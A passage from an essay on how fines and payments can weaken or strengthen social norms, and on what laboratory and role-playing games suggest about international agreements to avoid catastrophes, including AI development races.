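Money can weaken a norm. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, lateness stayed at the higher level. At the four centres that never had a fine, lateness hardly changed.

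The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teachers, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered the possibility that parents had feared some unknown consequence and inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. If so, the fine removed their fear rather than a norm against being late.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1997) asked people in a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. About half said yes, but only a quarter did when they were offered compensation. In a Swedish experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, payments also reduced the number of women willing to give blood. However, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of rewards for blood donors and found that nearly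 all the rewards had increased donations. Ireland's 2002 charge of 15 cents per plastic bag cut bag use by about 90 per cent, and people came to see carrying one as antisocial. So a small charge can strengthen a norm when people see the charge as a sign of social disapproval.

Paying countries to cooperate can still make sense. China and India joined the ozone treaty after rich countries offered money, and there is no sign that the payments made them care less about ozone. Small penalties are riskier. If a DNA company saves $4 per order by not screening and expects fines to average $1 per order, it may come to treat the fines as a licence fee. To avoid this, a penalty has to cost the offender more than it saves by breaking the rule, or carry real disgrace.

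### From students to governments

Unlike technology races, threshold games offer no prize for finishing first. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, includes such a prize in a mathematical model where teams compete to build powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams. It also tends to grow when teams know how capable their rivals are, because teams in a close race take more risks. Verification could therefore backfire if inspectors revealed how advanced each side was without also confirming that each side was holding back.

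Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2025) drew on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which participants act as governments and AI companies. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust, and races destabilised the simulated world. The game's organisers made these observations without a comparison group, so they are more useful for identifying how an agreement might fail than for estimating how often it would.

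Students playing for €40 are poor stand-ins for governments in some respects. A minister can take advice for months, has to satisfy voters and companies, and may lose office over a decision. No laboratory can reproduce the fear of a real pandemic or of a rival with better weapons. Milinski accepts that real negotiations are much more complex, but the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* reports that he believes the game captures the basic interaction. That defence is reasonable if the games are used to learn which changes help or hurt. The success of half of Milinski's groups does not mean that half of all treaties against a likely catastrophe will succeed.

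*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment closer to real diplomacy, in which groups elected representatives to play for them and could replace them after each game. Voters tended to choose selfish players, who contributed less and left fairer players to make up most of the shortfall. Everyone gained from the resulting cooperation, but the selfish representatives and their groups gained most. Governments may therefore bargain harder than their citizens would, and citizens may reward them for it.

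Brad LeVeck and colleagues (2014) recruited 102 senior people from policy and business, with an average of 21 years' experience in fields such as diplomacy. They played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The experienced players rejected low offers more often than students did, which suggests that they cared at least as much about fair treatment, even though they should have been more calculating. A sense of unfairness may therefore be another reason for countries to reject agreements that lock in a rival's lead.
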